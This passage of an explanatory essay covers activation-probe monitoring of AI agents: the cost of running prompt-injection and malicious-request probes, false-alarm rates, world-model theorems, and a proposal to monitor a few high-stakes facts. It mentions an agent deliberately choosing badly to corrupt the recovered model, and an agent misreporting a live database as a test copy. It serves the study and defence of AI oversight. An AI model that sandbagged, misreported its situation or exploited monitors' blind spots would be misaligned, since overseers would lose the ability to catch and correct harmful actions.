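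Adding a short instruction before reading a probe can make it work better on unfamiliar data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes for malicious requests on some datasets and tested them on others. After the user's message, they added a 29-token instruction to classify the input, read the activations, and then discarded the instruction so that it didn't change the model's reply. The method described earlier for asking an agent about a door without its knowledge works the same way. The added instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points and improved 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain seems to come from the request to classify rather than the category names. Adding a question about the lock might likewise make a probe transfer better, but the improvement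 would not show that the robot had considered the lock.

### What monitoring costs to run

Running a linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation vector. If the vector has 10,000 numbers, 1,000 probes would need about 20 million operations per token. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion operations to process the same token, so the probes would add about 0.01% to the computation.

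Developers already use probes in products. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on the tool outputs in many of its products, and putting probes in front of larger classifiers has cut the cost of monitoring for other risks by more than a factor of ten. David and Fomin describe more elaborate probes that János Kramár and colleagues developed for Google's Gemini models. These combine activations from many positions in the text. All these probes are designed to detect a kind of input, such as an attack or a harmful request. Their use is good evidence that developers can afford to read activations at scale, but there is no comparable evidence for a large set of world-state variables.

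Checking false alarms takes more time than running the probes. Kale and Vishwanath estimate the checking time for a case where 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and a slower model examines every output the probe flags. At the default threshold in known applications, the standard probe would flag 315,000 of every million outputs, and checking them at one second each would take about 88 hours. The probe with better training data would flag 74,000, which would take about 21 hours.

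Monitoring more facts multiplies this problem. Suppose each variable gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of steps, and the errors are independent. With 1,000 variables, the share of steps with at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

With five variables, it is about 0.5%.

Variables also need refitting whenever the model, its tools or the prompt format changes. This takes a modest amount of computing. Kale and Vishwanath used about 170 GPU-hours in total to collect about 23,000 runs for each of six models and extract the activations. The human effort is probably a larger burden, because someone has to write new matched cases, check the labels and investigate variables that stop working.

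### What the world-model theorems guarantee

Two theoretical results give some reason to expect a capable agent to contain information about its environment. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that performs well under enough different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about agents that can pursue many goals, in *General agents contain world models*. In that paper, the world model is a set of transition probabilities $P$, each being the chance that a particular action in one state leads to another particular state.

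The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on some share of pushes, and researchers want to know what share the robot has learned. They give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- switch on the left lamp, after which the door must open on at most $k$ of the next 100 pushes;
- switch on the right lamp, after which the door must open on more than $k$ of them.

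A competent robot chooses the lamp that makes success more likely. It should choose the lamp on the right when $k$ is small and the one on the left when $k$ is large. If it switches at around $k = 90$, it acts as though the door opens on about 90% of pushes. The researchers can repeat this test for every action and state without looking inside the robot.

Let $n$ be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let $\delta$ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ is then at most

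$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $n = 101$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a door that opens on 90% of pushes, the error is at most 4.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error could be 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability, so an agent could meet the competence condition and still treat the event as impossible. Safety often depends on rare events, and the theorem's guarantee is weakest for these relative to their probability.

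The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its rules don't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- It performs well on every goal up to the given length, although the proof uses only a small subset of these.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent observes its whole environment and always makes the same choice in the same situation. It also requires the agent to be competent at fewer goals. These changes bring the result closer to real agents, since the robot can't see the bolt, for example, and language models usually choose their words partly at random.

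Neither version identifies which part of an agent a monitor should read. The theorems establish that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. An agent that looked up every choice in an enormous table would also satisfy the theorems, even though no part of the table would represent the door. In a neural network, the information could be spread over many layers in a form that no linear probe can read.

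The theorems also concern the agent's knowledge of transition probabilities, which describe how the world changes, such as how often a push opens a stiff door. A mismatch monitor instead has to detect what the agent believes about the current state, such as whether this door is locked. An agent would often need an estimate of the current state to use its knowledge of how things change, but the theorems don't show that it stores that estimate as a separate variable.

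Recovering the model also requires a list of states, which a repository lacks, and an agent that pursues whatever goal the researchers set. An agent that deliberately chose badly during the questions would violate the competence assumption, and the recovered model could be wrong. For an agent that cooperates, the method could still provide a useful check on probes. If the robot's choices imply that a door opens on 90% of pushes, a probe for that estimate should also give about 90%.

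### Monitoring a few chosen facts

Overseers can avoid much of the difficulty by giving up on a complete picture and choosing a handful of facts whose misreading or misreporting would do serious harm. For an agent in a software repository, they might choose these:

- whether it is working on a live system or a test copy;
- whether the data it is about to delete exists anywhere else;
- whether a safety monitor is running;
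- whether the password it is using belongs to the person who set the task;
- whether the latest instruction came from the user or from a file the agent has read.

A sandbox can set each of these facts and record its value. Computing them would also help the agent, because each affects what it should do next. Five facts form only ten pairs, so testing each fact and each pair 200 times would take 3,000 runs.

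Suppose the agent is about to delete a database and writes that it is a test copy. If the variable reads "live system", the monitor can hold the command until a person checks it. If the variable matches what the agent wrote but the company's records list the database as live, the agent has probably made an honest mistake, and correcting it may be enough. If the variable gives no clear reading, the monitor should record that and use ordinary safeguards, such as requiring approval for every deletion.

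The facts should also mean the same thing across repositories. "This is a live system" does, but the meaning of "the file config.txt is correct" depends on the project. Kale and Vishwanath's results for new applications suggest that even a well-chosen fact will need new tests, and perhaps a new threshold, in each setting.

A monitor that tracks only a short list of variables will miss dangers that depend on other facts. Overseers could look for missing variables by applying natural language autoencoders and activation oracles to records of past incidents and near misses. They could then build matched cases for each candidate and add only those that pass the swap test.
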